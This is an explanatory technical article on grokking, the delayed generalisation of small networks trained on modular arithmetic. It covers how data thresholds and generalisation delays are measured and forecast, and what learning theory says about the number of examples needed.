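# How much data and training a small neural network needs to move from memorising to generalising

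## Memorisation, delayed generalisation and the standard experiment

Grokking is a pattern in which a neural network fits its training examples perfectly, keeps failing on new examples for a long time, and then, often suddenly, starts getting them right. Researchers at OpenAI named it in January 2022, using a word from a Robert Heinlein novel. Most experiments on it use small networks and small arithmetic tasks that train in minutes. Even so, there is no settled way yet to calculate from the task, network and training recipe how many examples the network needs to generalise at all, or how many training steps that will take.

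### How training works

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In a classification task, it scores every possible answer for a given input, and the answer with the highest score is its prediction. The experimenter splits the examples into a training set, used to adjust the weights, and a held-out set (also called a "test" or "validation" set), used only to measure performance on new examples. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct.

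Training minimises the loss, which changes more smoothly than accuracy. In these experiments the loss is usually the cross-entropy, which converts the network's scores into probabilities and averages minus the logarithm of the right answer's probability over the examples. The loss keeps falling as the network gives higher probabilities to answers it already gets right, and it never quite reaches zero, so training can still change the network after it has fitted its training set.

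Each training step computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights alters the loss most, and uses it to adjust the weights slightly to lower the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. If each step uses the whole training set (a "full batch"), one step is one epoch, a complete pass through the data. Most grokking experiments add weight decay, which shrinks all weights by a small fixed fraction at every step. This fraction is the learning rate times the weight decay. With the common values of 0.001 and 1, it is 0.001, so a weight affected only by decay would halve in about 693 steps. Weight decay therefore favours solutions that fit the data with small weights. The usual measure of the weights' overall size is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of their squares.

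The optimiser, here usually AdamW, is the rule that turns gradients into steps. Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its own gradient. AdamW first divides that gradient by a running average of its recent size, so weights with small gradients move about as fast as weights with large ones, and it applies weight decay separately from this scaling. A commenter under *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, a blog post that later grew into one of the field's main papers, illustrated the difference with a toy model. In it, a hundred weights each store one example, and one more weight serves all hundred examples. Plain gradient descent mostly moves the shared weight, whereas AdamW moves all 101 at the same speed and so memorises first. The toy model is still a useful picture of the optimiser, but the commenter, who had offered it as an explanation of grokking,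 later withdrew that explanation because the same scaling also evens out the forces that resist weight decay.

The choice of optimiser matters a good deal. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026), AdamW generalised on addition modulo 97 in all three runs, while plain gradient descent with the same learning rate and weight decay was still near chance on the training set after 20,000 steps. This was a single configuration, without momentum or longer runs, so it does not prove that plain gradient descent cannot generalise. It does suggest that step counts from AdamW experiments apply only to AdamW.

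### A table with hidden cells

Modular addition means adding two numbers from 0 to p − 1 and keeping the remainder after division by p, the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, for example, p = 12 and nine plus five is two. The p² possible pairs fill a square table with one answer in each cell. The experimenter shows the network a random share of the cells, called the training fraction, and hides the rest.

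The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 8 comes after 7, so it has to learn any structure from the visible cells. It can get all of those cells right by memorising them one by one, but this does not help with the hidden cells, where a random guess is right one time in p.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) on a dozen tables of this kind. It had two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols. Their best-known run is division modulo 97 with half of the table used for training. Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Held-out accuracy improved very little until about step 100,000 and approached the same level only near step one million. They left weight decay out of this run to show how late generalisation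 can begin, so the delay is an extreme case. Held-out loss rose from roughly step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell, so the common rule of stopping when held-out loss climbs would have ended training in the first thousandth of the run.

For forecasting, their result on the amount of data matters more. It comes from a table called S5, which combines every pair of the 120 ways of reordering five objects by doing one after the other, giving 14,400 cells. Power and colleagues recorded when held-out accuracy first reached 99% and took the median over seven random seeds (a seed fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights). With 25–30% of the table used for training, removing one percentage point of the table (144 cells) raised that median time by 40–50%. If the rate holds across the whole range, going from 30% down to 25% multiplies the training time by between 5.4 and 7.6. The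 time to fit the training set changed little, staying between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and tending, if anything, to fall as the data shrank. They saw a similarly steep rise in generalisation time on every task they could get to generalise.

So data and training time trade off against each other, and the number of examples a network needs depends on the maximum number of training steps allowed, called the step budget. Papers differ on whether the definition of a data threshold should include a step budget.

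The amount of data needed also depends on how the network is trained. Power and colleagues trained networks on S5 for up to 100,000 steps, trying full and partial batches, different learning rates, added noise, dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) and weight decay. Weight decay more than halved the number of examples needed compared with most of the other interventions. The networks generalised only when the learning rate was within a range of about one order of magnitude.

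The amount of data needed also depended on the operation. Operations that give the same result when the two inputs are swapped, such as x + y, tended to need less data than similar ones that don't, such as x − y. On some operations, including x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks never generalised within the training budget, even with 95% of the table visible. The experiment doesn't show whether ten or a hundred times more steps would have helped. When Power and colleagues assigned wrong answers to as many as 3,000 training examples, the networks still reached 100% training accuracy every time, so a lack of capacity to memorise doesn't explain these results. Up to 1,000 wrong answers did little harm to generalisation.

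### What a network computes once it has generalised

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, analysed a network that had generalised on addition modulo 113 and found that it adds by rotation. The network turns each number a into a position on a circle, given by the cosine and sine of 2πka/113, for a few whole numbers k called key frequencies. In the main run these were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The middle layers multiply the cosines and sines for a by those for b, and the products combine to give the cosines and sines for a + b through identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. To score a candidate answer c, the last layers compute cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) for each key frequency and add the results. Each of these terms peaks when c is the right answer. A single frequency would not separate the candidates well, since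 at k = 14 a candidate that is off by 8 still scores 0.998 out of 1. But the same candidate scores −0.990 at k = 35, and only the right answer scores high at all five frequencies. The method works for hidden cells exactly as it does for visible ones.

Nanda and colleagues found direct evidence for this account. When they deleted everything except the key frequencies from the network's output, the loss fell by 70%. When they deleted the key frequencies instead, the network did worse than chance. Every network they trained with weight decay that generalised used some version of the method, though the key frequencies differed between runs and their number ranged from two to five. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) adds that weight decay reduces the number of frequencies as training continues.

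### The reference run

The main run in that paper has become a standard experiment. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (Torkamani, Gouk and Sarkar, 2026) used it as a benchmark as recently as October 2026. Training for 40,000 steps took 3.7 minutes on one graphics card, so checking a forecast about this run takes little compute. The run's settings are as follows.

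| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Task | Addition modulo 113, 12,769 pairs |
| Training set | 30% of the pairs, about 3,831 |
| Held-out set | The remaining pairs, about 8,938 |
| Network | One-layer transformer, width 128, four attention heads, 512 hidden units |
| Optimiser | AdamW, full batch |
| Learning rate | 0.001 |
| Weight decay | 1 |
| Length | 40,000 steps |

From these dimensions the network has about 226,000 weights, or 59 for every training pair, which leaves ample room for memorising.

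Nanda and colleagues put generalisation at around step 10,000. An independent replication, 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, gives exact figures for the same settings and 3,830 training pairs (30% of 12,769, rounded down). Training accuracy passed 99% at step 136, and held-out accuracy passed 90% at step 10,017. These are the reference run's memorisation and generalisation times, and the delay between them is 9,881 steps. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) uses the same two accuracy thresholds.

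Nanda and colleagues put the end of memorisation much later, at about step 1,400 in all five of their seeds. They were marking a phase in the loss curves, and training loss keeps falling well after accuracy passes 99%. The difference of some 1,300 steps is small compared with a delay of nearly 10,000, but it matters a lot when the delay is expressed as a ratio, because the later endpoint reduces that ratio from 74 to 7.

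Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network relied on the wave solution by removing the key frequencies from its output and tracking the resulting training loss. That loss rose from about step 1,400 to step 9,400 while the ordinary training and held-out losses stayed flat, so the network was already building the general solution alongside the memorised one. Held-out loss dropped only from about step 9,400 to step 14,000, when weight decay removed what remained of the memorised answers.

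The figure of 10,000 steps varies between runs. The five seeds generalised at different times, although all had finished memorising at about the same point. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) describes five networks with nearly the same set-up, apart from a scheduled learning rate, whose held-out loss fell only after about 20,000 of 60,000 steps. Some variation remains even when the seed is fixed. An earlier run by 575-lab with identical settings, seed and data ended with five frequencies instead of four and 99.84% held-out accuracy instead of 100%. 575-lab attributes this to tiny differences in the order in which the graphics card adds numbers, amplified over 40,000 steps. A sensible forecast for the reference run is therefore a range, and an error of a few thousand steps is minor.

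The amount of data affects the outcome far more than the seed does. With 10% or 20% of the pairs, Nanda and colleagues' networks had not generalised after 40,000 steps. With 30–50% they generalised late, and with 60% or more they generalised with no appreciable delay. For this training setup and number of steps, the data threshold therefore lies between 2,554 pairs (20%) and 3,831 pairs (30%).

The amount of data needed to generalise is neither a fixed number of pairs nor a fixed fraction of them across moduli. At modulus 401, networks trained on 10% of the pairs (about 16,080) memorised and never generalised, while those trained on 20% generalised immediately. At modulus 53, training on 30% of the pairs (843) failed to produce generalisation with weight decay 1 but succeeded with weight decay 5. 575-lab kept weight decay at 1 but used half of the pairs (1,404), and saw generalisation at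 step 1,637. So 1,404 examples are enough at modulus 53 and 16,080 are too few at modulus 401, although the larger modulus needs a smaller share of its pairs.

Weight decay also strongly affects when a network generalises. Nanda and colleagues state that less weight decay means slower generalisation, and their plots agree, but their appendix gives about 3,000 steps at weight decay 0.3 and 20,000 at 3.0. It most likely swaps the two step counts. With no weight decay or other regularisation, their networks did not generalise at all. The network in Power and colleagues' division run did generalise without regularisation, but it had shown almost no generalisation by step 100,000. The standard run stops at 40,000, so shorter training may fully explain the different results.

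### The two quantities to predict

Before training starts, a forecaster has to predict the data threshold, which is the smallest training set from which a given recipe generalises, and the generalisation time for a training set above that threshold. Memorisation is quick and varies little, so nearly all the uncertainty about timing comes from the delay between memorisation and generalisation. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that they had no general criterion for predicting when the transition would happen. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, September 2026) still described the transition's timing across training settings as "uncharacterized" before fitting a formula to it.

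Extending the curve of held-out accuracy against training steps, the usual starting point for a forecast in most of machine learning, would not predict when the reference run generalises. Accuracy stays close to the chance level of 0.9% for thousands of steps, and the slope there does not indicate whether the rise will come at step 10,000 or step 20,000. Held-out loss can be misleading, as in the division run, where it climbed for most of the delay before generalisation. Training loss is no better a guide, since *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) shows that a network's internal features can change, and its held-out accuracy recover, while the training loss stays nearly level. The weights do show earlier signs of generalisation. In 575-lab's run, one of the four final frequencies had formed a clean circle by step 4,100. But finding that circle requires some knowledge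 of the solution and a run already under way.

The other familiar curve plots final accuracy against the amount of data. On ordinary tasks it climbs gradually, so a few small training sets give a fair idea of how well a larger one would do. Here, Power and colleagues found that final accuracy stays at 100% over a range of training sizes, while the time needed to reach it grows as the data shrinks. Below that range the runs fail. In the reference set-up, the failures at 10% and 20% look alike, and they cannot show whether the threshold is nearer 21% or 29%, or whether the network with 20% of the pairs only needed more than 40,000 steps.

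## Defining and measuring the data threshold and the delay

The threshold or delay that an experiment reports depends on the network and on five choices by the experimenter: the accuracy levels, the step budget, the training fractions, the number of seeds, and how to treat runs that never generalise. Papers differ on all five, so they can report different numbers for very similar networks.

### Accuracy levels, budgets, fractions and seeds

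The delay starts when training accuracy reaches a chosen level and ends when held-out accuracy reaches its own chosen level. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* uses 99% for both, Kataria uses 99% for training and 95% for held-out accuracy, and Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2024), in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, use 90% for both. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, require held-out accuracy to average above 98% and stay steady over a window of 1,000 steps, which rules out a brief spike. Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, measure from zero training error to zero test error. That suits their solvable model, but by that definition 575-lab's earlier run, which ended at 99.84% held-out accuracy, would be a failure.

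For the reference run, the accuracy level chosen probably shifts the generalisation time by a few thousand steps at most, since the held-out loss falls between about steps 9,400 and 14,000. The level also affects trends fitted across many runs. In Kataria's sweep, raising it from 85% to 99% held-out accuracy cut the number of runs that passed from 301 to 287, and the estimated speed-up from doubling the data fell from 4.4 times to 3.7 times.

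The maximum number of training steps varies even within a paper. Power and colleagues allowed 100,000 steps for most experiments, 500,000 for the S5 timing curve and a million for the division run. Nanda and colleagues stopped at 40,000, as did Bi and colleagues.

The spacing of the training fractions limits how precisely an experiment can locate a threshold. At modulus 113, a gap of ten percentage points, as in the reference set-up, is 1,277 pairs, while a gap of one point is 128.

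Near the threshold, some seeds generalise within the budget and others don't, so the definition also needs a success rate. Half is a natural choice, because it makes the threshold the point where the median generalisation time equals the budget. Average accuracy is a poor substitute because it doesn't show how many runs generalised. Power and colleagues compared operations by averaging the best accuracy of three runs, and an average of 67% could mean two perfect runs and one at chance, or three networks that each learned part of the table. Three seeds are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If all three succeed, the true rate could still be as low as 37% at the usual 95% confidence, compared with 94% if fifty out of fifty succeed.

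The spread across seeds also depends on what the seed changes. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, vary both the starting weights and the choice of training examples. Bi and colleagues draw one training set for each modulus and fraction and reuse it for all 50 seeds. Their spread therefore leaves out variation from the choice of examples, so a forecast for a run on a new training set should allow for more variation than they report.

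### Runs that never generalise

If a run reaches 40,000 steps without generalising, we know only that its generalisation time, if it has one, is above 40,000. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. Researchers who predict how long computer programs will take face the same problem when they stop slow programs early. *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012) notes that most earlier work in that field treated a stopped program as if it had finished at the time limit. Leaving out the stopped runs is no better, because the runs that finish in time are not a fair sample of all runs, as *X-CAL* (2021) explains.

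Suppose five runs each have a budget of 40,000 steps. Three generalise, at steps 12,000, 18,000 and 30,000. The fourth crashes at step 15,000, and the fifth runs to the end without generalising. The three successes average 20,000 steps, and treating the other two as if they had generalised when they stopped gives an average of 23,000, but both figures are too low.

The Kaplan–Meier estimator counts each run until it generalises or stops. *Too much information* (2022) applies it to logic solvers that ran out of time. Each time a run generalises, the estimator multiplies the estimated share of runs that have not yet generalised by the fraction of active runs that did not generalise at that step. Here that fraction is 4/5 at step 12,000, 2/3 at step 18,000 (the crashed run has dropped out) and 1/2 at step 30,000. The estimated share falls to 80%, then 53%, then 27%, so the estimated median is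 30,000 steps.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) excludes censored times from its averages. Its comparison of training fractions covers only 14 of 25 combinations of modulus and fraction, because one of the two model sizes being compared could not be determined in the rest. Excluding censored runs distorts the averages most near the threshold, where only the fastest runs finish in time, so training time appears to rise less steeply than it does.

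Kaplan–Meier gives no estimate beyond the last observed generalisation, so it gives no median if most runs fail to generalise. A parametric survival model can extend the estimate by assuming a shape for the distribution of times. Kataria fitted a Weibull model to 356 runs, 59 of them censored. But a standard Weibull model assumes that every run eventually generalises, which is in doubt below the threshold. Survival models called cure models allow for some runs never generalising and seem a better match.

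### The smallest set within a budget and the smallest set that would ever work

"Data threshold" has two meanings. The budgeted threshold is the smallest training set from which at least half the seeds generalise within a stated budget of training steps. The limiting threshold is the smallest training set from which at least half would generalise with unlimited training. A larger budget can only add to the number of seeds that count as generalising, so the budgeted threshold falls towards the limiting one as the budget grows.

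In Power and colleagues' S5 experiments, each percentage point of data removed multiplied the median time to generalise by 1.4 to 1.5. At that rate, training for ten times as many steps would lower the measured threshold by between ln 10 / ln 1.5 = 5.7 and ln 10 / ln 1.4 = 6.8 percentage points. An experimenter who found a threshold of 30% with 100,000 steps would find one of about 23% or 24% with a million.

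The same rate gives a rough guess for the reference set-up, although the task and network differ. With 30% of the pairs, the network needs about 10,000 steps to generalise. The budget of 40,000 steps is four times that, which would lower the share of pairs needed by 3.4 to 4.1 percentage points and put the budgeted threshold at about 26%. The network that failed with 20% of the pairs would have needed between 290,000 and 580,000 steps. At the speed of the reference run, that would take half an hour to an hour on one graphics card, so the guess is easy to check.

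### Exponential growth or divergence

Whether a positive limiting threshold exists depends on how training time grows as the data shrinks. Power and colleagues called the growth exponential, and *Predator-Prey Model* (2025) also reports that generalisation time follows an exponential law in sample size. Under an exponential law, the time is finite for every training set, however small. This cannot be true of the smallest training sets, because a network cannot learn anything about a number that never appears in its training examples, but it could be true well below the sizes used in published experiments.

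Beck and colleagues instead interpret the S5 curve as showing a critical training fraction, above which the network always generalises perfectly and below which it never does. In their solvable model, the delay grows without limit as the data approaches such a point, an effect physicists call critical slowing down. In another solvable model, from *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar-Sinai, 2023), the delay grows roughly as the inverse square of the distance to the threshold.

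The two laws can look almost identical over the range an experiment covers. Both columns in the table below start from 10,000 steps at 30% of the data. One multiplies the number of steps by 1.45 for each percentage point of data removed. The other uses an inverse-square divergence, with the threshold set at 21.7% so that the two columns agree at 25%.

| Training fraction | Steps, exponential law | Steps, diverging law |
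|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 28% | 21,000 | 17,000 |
| 26% | 44,000 | 38,000 |
| 25% | 64,000 | 64,000 |
| 24% | 93,000 | 133,000 |
| 23% | 135,000 | 427,000 |
| 22% | 195,000 | 9.8 million |
| 21% | 283,000 | never |

At data fractions between 25% and 30%, the two laws' predictions differ by at most 24%, which is not much more than the variation between seeds in many experiments. The predictions differ clearly only at fractions of 23% and below, where a run stopped at 100,000 steps would count as a failure under either law.

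Training for more steps can help test both laws. If networks generalised at 21%, that would rule out this diverging law, but not another with a threshold at 18%. If they still failed at 22% after several million steps, that would be strong evidence against the exponential law. Successes at lower percentages can therefore reduce the upper limit on the threshold, but no number of them can prove that there is no threshold.

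### Finite-size scaling

Physicists face a similar difficulty with phase transitions, such as a magnet losing its magnetism as it warms. The transition is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system, so it looks blurred in any real sample or simulation. Physicists therefore repeat the measurement at several system sizes, a method called finite-size scaling. At a true transition, the curves get steeper as the system grows, and the curves for suitably chosen quantities cross at nearly the same point for every size. Stretching the horizontal axis by the right power of the size should then make the curves coincide. In a smooth crossover, the change stays gradual however large the system gets.

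The sharpening can be calculated in Beck and colleagues' model. Its data points have d random coordinates, and training leads to perfect generalisation only if no flat boundary through the origin has all the training points on one side. For large d, this takes two examples per coordinate. With 10% more examples, the chance that a training set fails is 33% for d = 10, 9% for d = 100 and about one in 100,000 for d = 1,000. With exactly two examples per coordinate, it is 50% for every d, so the curves for different d cross there. The range of examples per coordinate over which the outcome is uncertain narrows in proportion to one over the square root of d.

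For modular addition, the natural measure of size is the modulus. Bi and colleagues used it to test whether grokking has a true transition as the training fraction changes. Their first sweep covered 13 prime moduli from 53 to 251 and ten training fractions from 15% to 80%, with 50 seeds for each combination, for a total of 6,500 runs. A second sweep of 3,300 runs sampled the boundary more finely, with six moduli from 149 to 397 and fractions from 36% to 46% in one-point steps. Every run used the same two-layer transformer of width 128, with AdamW, a learning rate of 0.0005, weight decay 1, batches of 512 and at most 40,000 steps.

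They measured how concentrated the network's internal activity was, rather than its accuracy. They fed it held-out pairs, recorded the activations just before the output layer, and found the directions in which these varied most. Their measure, m, is the logarithm of the variance along the top five directions divided by the variance along all the others. It rises when a network replaces scattered, memorised features with a few organised ones. They averaged m over the last 40 checkpoints of each run, which was sensible because *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) found that such measures are still changing when a network generalises.

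The curves of m against training fraction steepened as the modulus grew. To look for a crossing, Bi and colleagues calculated a version of the Binder cumulant, 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²), where the angle brackets mean an average over seeds. It describes the shape of the distribution of m without depending on its units. The cumulant curves for different moduli crossed near a training fraction of 39% in the first sweep, with a spread of 5.7 points, and near 41.8% in the second, with a spread of 1.9 points. Neither sweep showed a significant drift with size. These figures involve some judgement because they leave out stray crossings outside the main cluster.

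The variation in m between seeds peaks near the boundary. The height of this peak helps distinguish a true transition, where it should keep growing with the modulus, from a smooth crossover, where it should level off. Bi and colleagues fitted a curve of each kind, each with two adjustable parameters, and compared them using the Akaike information criterion, which scores how well a model fits given its number of parameters. The growing curve scored better by 11.4 points in the first sweep and 16.8 in the second. By convention, a gap above 10 means the worse-scoring model has very little support. But the comparison rests on few points, because each modulus gives only one peak, and it rules out only one simple form of levelling off.

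The stricter tests failed or gave no answer. How well the curves collapsed depended on the fitting method, and one version fitted so closely that Bi and colleagues suspected overfitting or too narrow a range of moduli. Estimates of the power needed for the stretching, made by comparing pairs of moduli, ranged from 0.5 to 3.0. They also could not tell whether the change is continuous or a jump between two distinct states. The cumulant at the two largest moduli gave some sign of a jump, but a jump would require the 50 seeds to split into two groups, and they did not. Bi and colleagues conclude that the change behaves like a transition and that the data strongly disfavour a smooth crossover, but they leave the type of transition unresolved.

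For a forecaster, the main weakness is the fixed training budget. At a training fraction of 40%, 40,000 batches of 512 amount to about 18,000 passes through the data at modulus 53 but only 325 at modulus 397. The boundary near 42% is therefore specific to training for 40,000 steps, and may or may not be close to the limiting threshold. Repeating the second sweep with ten times as many steps would help to distinguish the two cases, because a limiting threshold would not move, while the S5 rate would lower the boundary by about six percentage points.

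The 42% figure also does not apply to other training setups. The reference run generalises at 30%, and Nanda and colleagues' networks at modulus 401 generalised immediately at 20%. Bi and colleagues used half that learning rate, small batches and a deeper network, but did not test which of these raises the boundary. The boundary also varied by operation in their original sweeps: 41% for addition, 43% for multiplication and 46.5% for subtraction.

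Chen and colleagues applied finite-size scaling to training time, holding the training fraction at 50%. They trained a two-layer network without attention 350 times across seven moduli and recorded when each run first reached 50% test accuracy. The spread of these times relative to their average scaled as the modulus to the power −0.71, so doubling the modulus reduces the relative spread by about 40%. Their curves also collapsed onto one, which Bi and colleagues could not achieve reliably. Larger moduli should therefore have more predictable timing, at least far from the threshold. With weight decay at 15, all 30 runs in their main experiment at modulus 97 reached 99% test accuracy between epochs 170 and 182, so the result provides little evidence about the long delays near the threshold.

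### Judging a forecast

A formula with a few adjustable constants can fit almost any set of past runs, so a forecast should be tested on configurations that were not used to fit it. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* sets its constants from one combination of learning rate, weight decay and modulus, then predicts the delay in 26 runs with other learning rates and weight decays. The average error was 17.7%, over delays that differed by a factor of 41. The error rose to 23.3% over a set of 46 runs that included other network types and moduli, and it was 67% at modulus 53. The held-out runs therefore need to differ from the fitted ones in the same ways as the runs people will want to forecast.

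A forecast's error also needs to be compared with the variation between seeds, which can't be predicted from the settings alone. In that study, repeated runs of one configuration varied by about 20%. If this is the standard deviation of a bell curve, predicting the true average for every run would still give an average error of about 16%, so an error of 17.7% leaves very little room for improvement. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, report an average error of 34.6% over 60 seeds, which probably leaves much more. Both forecasts use the weight norm at memorisation, so they can't be made until a run reaches that point, after about 136 steps in the reference case.

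The forecast should also be more accurate than a simple baseline. Predicting the same delay for every run is too weak a baseline when delays differ 41-fold. A better one assumes that the delay is inversely proportional to the learning rate times the weight decay, and fits the constant of proportionality to one run. Both of these formulas already contain that relation, so the comparison measures how much the weight norm improves the forecast. For the data threshold, a simple baseline would be the training fraction that worked at the nearest modulus already measured.

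Percentage errors treat high and low forecasts unequally. If a run takes 10,000 steps to generalise, forecasts of 5,000 and 20,000 are both wrong by a factor of two, but their percentage errors are 50% and 100%. The ratio of forecast to outcome avoids this problem. Neither measure can be calculated for runs that never generalised, and leaving those runs out hides a forecast's worst mistakes. If a run stops at 40,000 steps without generalising, a forecast of 60,000 could still be correct, but a forecast of 10,000 was too low.

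## Estimating the number of examples from learning theory

Learning theory is the part of computer science that works out how many examples a learner needs before it can handle new ones. Its results include lower bounds, which are numbers of examples below which a given kind of learner must fail, and upper bounds, which are numbers that are enough for a given kind of learner to succeed. Most of the bounds for modular addition give only the order of growth. "Order p²" means some constant times p², and the constant is often unknown. These bounds mostly concern the limiting threshold, because they describe what a learner can achieve however long it trains.

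### Seeing every number at least once

Numbers are only symbols to the network, so if 57 is never the answer in the training set, the network has no evidence about which sums make 57. It only learns to give 57 a low score. Each random pair shows one of the p possible answers, so n random pairs miss p(1 − 1/p)ⁿ answers on average. That average falls to about one at n = p log p (natural logarithm), which for p = 113 is 534 pairs, or 4% of the table. Seeing every answer takes about 600 pairs on average.

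The examples must also cover the input numbers. A transformer uses the same input weights for a number in either position, so about 267 pairs would be enough to do this, but covering the answers still takes 534 pairs.

Huang and Li (2025) turned this kind of argument into a theorem in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*. They assume that renaming the answers in the training set would rename the learner's predictions in the same way and change nothing else. Gradient descent and Adam meet this condition if the output weights start as independent random numbers. Such a learner treats all unseen answers alike. If K answers are missing from the training set, it gets at most one in K of the pairs with those answers right, so its average error is at least (K − 1)/p.

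From this they derive that reliably reaching an error of ε takes at least (p − 1)(log(1/ε) − 1) random pairs, which is 404 pairs for 1% error at p = 113. The theorem holds only for "sufficiently large" moduli, and 113 may be too small, but the step about unseen answers holds for any modulus. With 404 pairs, about 3.1 answers are unseen on average, so the average error is at least 1.9%.

These are safe minimums but are far below the measured threshold. In the reference set-up, the networks that failed with 10% and 20% of the pairs had 2.4 and 4.8 times as many pairs as coverage requires. Even at 10%, the chance that any answer was missing is about 0.1%, so gaps in coverage almost certainly don't explain the failures.

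### Counting the weights

A small family of networks can produce only a limited number of different tables. If a network from the family fits many random cells of the addition table, it is unlikely to have done so by luck, so it probably has the other cells right too. Huang and Li measure the size of a family by its Natarajan dimension. This is the largest number of inputs that can each be assigned two different candidate answers so that, for every way of picking one answer per input, some network in the family gives all the picked answers.

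They prove that any two-layer network with d hidden units that fits its training set will generalise once that set contains of order d × p examples, up to logarithmic factors. The result covers sine units, which output the sine of their input, and the more common ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged.

Two sine units are enough for modular addition. One computes the sine of 2π(a + b)/p and the other the cosine, which is all the rotation method needs for a single frequency. For sine networks of a fixed width, the upper bound on the number of examples is therefore of order p, the same as the lower bound apart from logarithmic factors.

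The networks in grokking experiments are much wider. The reference network has 512 hidden units, and 512 × 113 is 57,856, which is 4.5 times the number of possible pairs. However, this network is a transformer, which the theorem does not cover. Huang and Li also prove a bound for sine networks that does not depend on width. It requires on the order of p² examples, which is the whole table for sums of two numbers. The bound is more useful for longer sums, which have far more possible inputs.

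Their experiments broadly support the theory. With a fixed amount of data, narrower two-layer networks did better on new examples, as long as they were wide enough to train. The researchers also trained one-layer transformers to add three numbers modulo 97, using between 4,000 and 24,000 of the 912,673 possible triples. Transformers with sine units needed substantially fewer examples than those with ReLU units. So the type of hidden unit can change the data threshold considerably, even for the same task and modulus.

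### Learning with fixed features

A wide network can often memorise its training set while each weight moves only slightly. During that time, its output depends almost linearly on the changes in the weights. The coefficients of this linear relation measure how strongly each weight affects the output for a given input. They stay close to their initial values, so they act as fixed features of the input. Multiplying the corresponding features of two inputs and adding up the products gives a measure of the inputs' similarity, called a kernel. The network's prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the training inputs. This phase is called the kernel regime, and it lasts until the features start to change, which is when feature learning begins.

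Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues proposed in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2024) that grokking is the move from the first phase to the second. Their evidence came from rescaling a network's output, which changes how fast it learns features. According to *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024), Kumar and colleagues expected grokking only when the training set is large enough to make generalisation possible but not so large that it is easy.

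Mohamadi and colleagues investigated why so many different networks fail to generalise on modular addition during the kernel regime. They studied a two-layer network whose hidden units square their inputs. Gromov (2023) had used this design in *Grokking modular arithmetic* to write down an explicit solution to the task.

The argument starts from a symmetry. Suppose someone randomly renames the numbers in the first position, those in the second position and the answers, each separately. Because the network's weights start as independent random numbers, training on the renamed table leads to the same range of outcomes with the names exchanged, whether the optimiser is gradient descent or Adam. The network's expected error on addition therefore equals its average error over all the renamed tables, most of which look nothing like arithmetic.

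There are about 10⁵⁴⁷ distinct renamed tables at p = 113, and a training set of n pairs can have at most 113ⁿ different sequences of answers. By this count, telling all the tables apart takes at least 267 pairs, which is fewer than coverage needs.

The learner needs so much data because of the symmetry and its fixed features together. With a fixed kernel and n training pairs, it can only produce combinations of n × p functions, one for each training pair and possible answer. A full set of scores has p³ entries, one for each of the p possible answers to each of the p² pairs. The renamed tables are spread almost evenly over this p³-dimensional space, so the available functions capture only about np/p³, or n/p², of a typical table, and the rest remains as error.

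More exactly, the expected squared loss is at least 1 − 1/p − (n/p²)e^(2/(p−1)) times the loss from giving every answer a score of zero. The squared loss adds up the squared differences between the network's scores and the correct ones. At p = 113 with 30% of the pairs, at least 69% of the all-zero loss remains. Cutting that loss in half takes at least 48% of the pairs, or about 6,160. As the modulus grows, the share needed to halve the loss stays close to half, while the share needed for coverage keeps shrinking.

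The proof is about squared loss, and a network can have a high squared loss and still be perfectly accurate. For example, a network could give the right answer a score of 0.17 and every other answer zero, when the target score for the right answer is one. Its squared loss would be 69% of the loss from scoring every answer zero, which the bound permits at 30% of the pairs. But it would be perfectly accurate, because the right answer would always have the highest score. So the theorem does not rule out perfect accuracy in the kernel regime. Mohamadi and colleagues conjectured that a similar bound on classification errors may be possible, but did not prove it.

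They also proved that a wide enough network can fit all its training examples without leaving the kernel regime, and their experiments suggest that this is roughly what happens. The measured kernel barely changed until the network had fitted its training set, and then changed drastically. A one-layer transformer behaved the same way.

Smaller starting weights shortened the delay and could remove it. Small weights have to grow a lot before the network can fit anything, so it leaves the kernel regime before it memorises. But the networks also trained more slowly and took longer to reach their final accuracy. A shorter delay therefore doesn't always mean that the network generalises sooner.

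### Solutions with a large margin

Once a network can change its features, it can generalise from less data. Mohamadi and colleagues prove an upper bound for this phase that depends on the margin, which is the smallest difference, across all training pairs, between the right answer's score and the highest wrong score. In their network, every score is a sum of products of three weights, so doubling all the weights multiplies the margin by eight. To remove this effect, they divide the margin by the cube of the largest weight.

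The proof has three steps. The first is to construct a solution from sines and cosines. It has 8p hidden units, no weight larger than one, and a margin of order p, so the best possible margin is at least that large.

The second step adds random noise to every weight. The effects of the noise on different hidden units partly cancel, so noise of size s changes the scores by only about √h × s³, where h is the number of hidden units. Both h and the margin are of order p, so the predictions on the training set stay the same until s reaches about p^(1/6).

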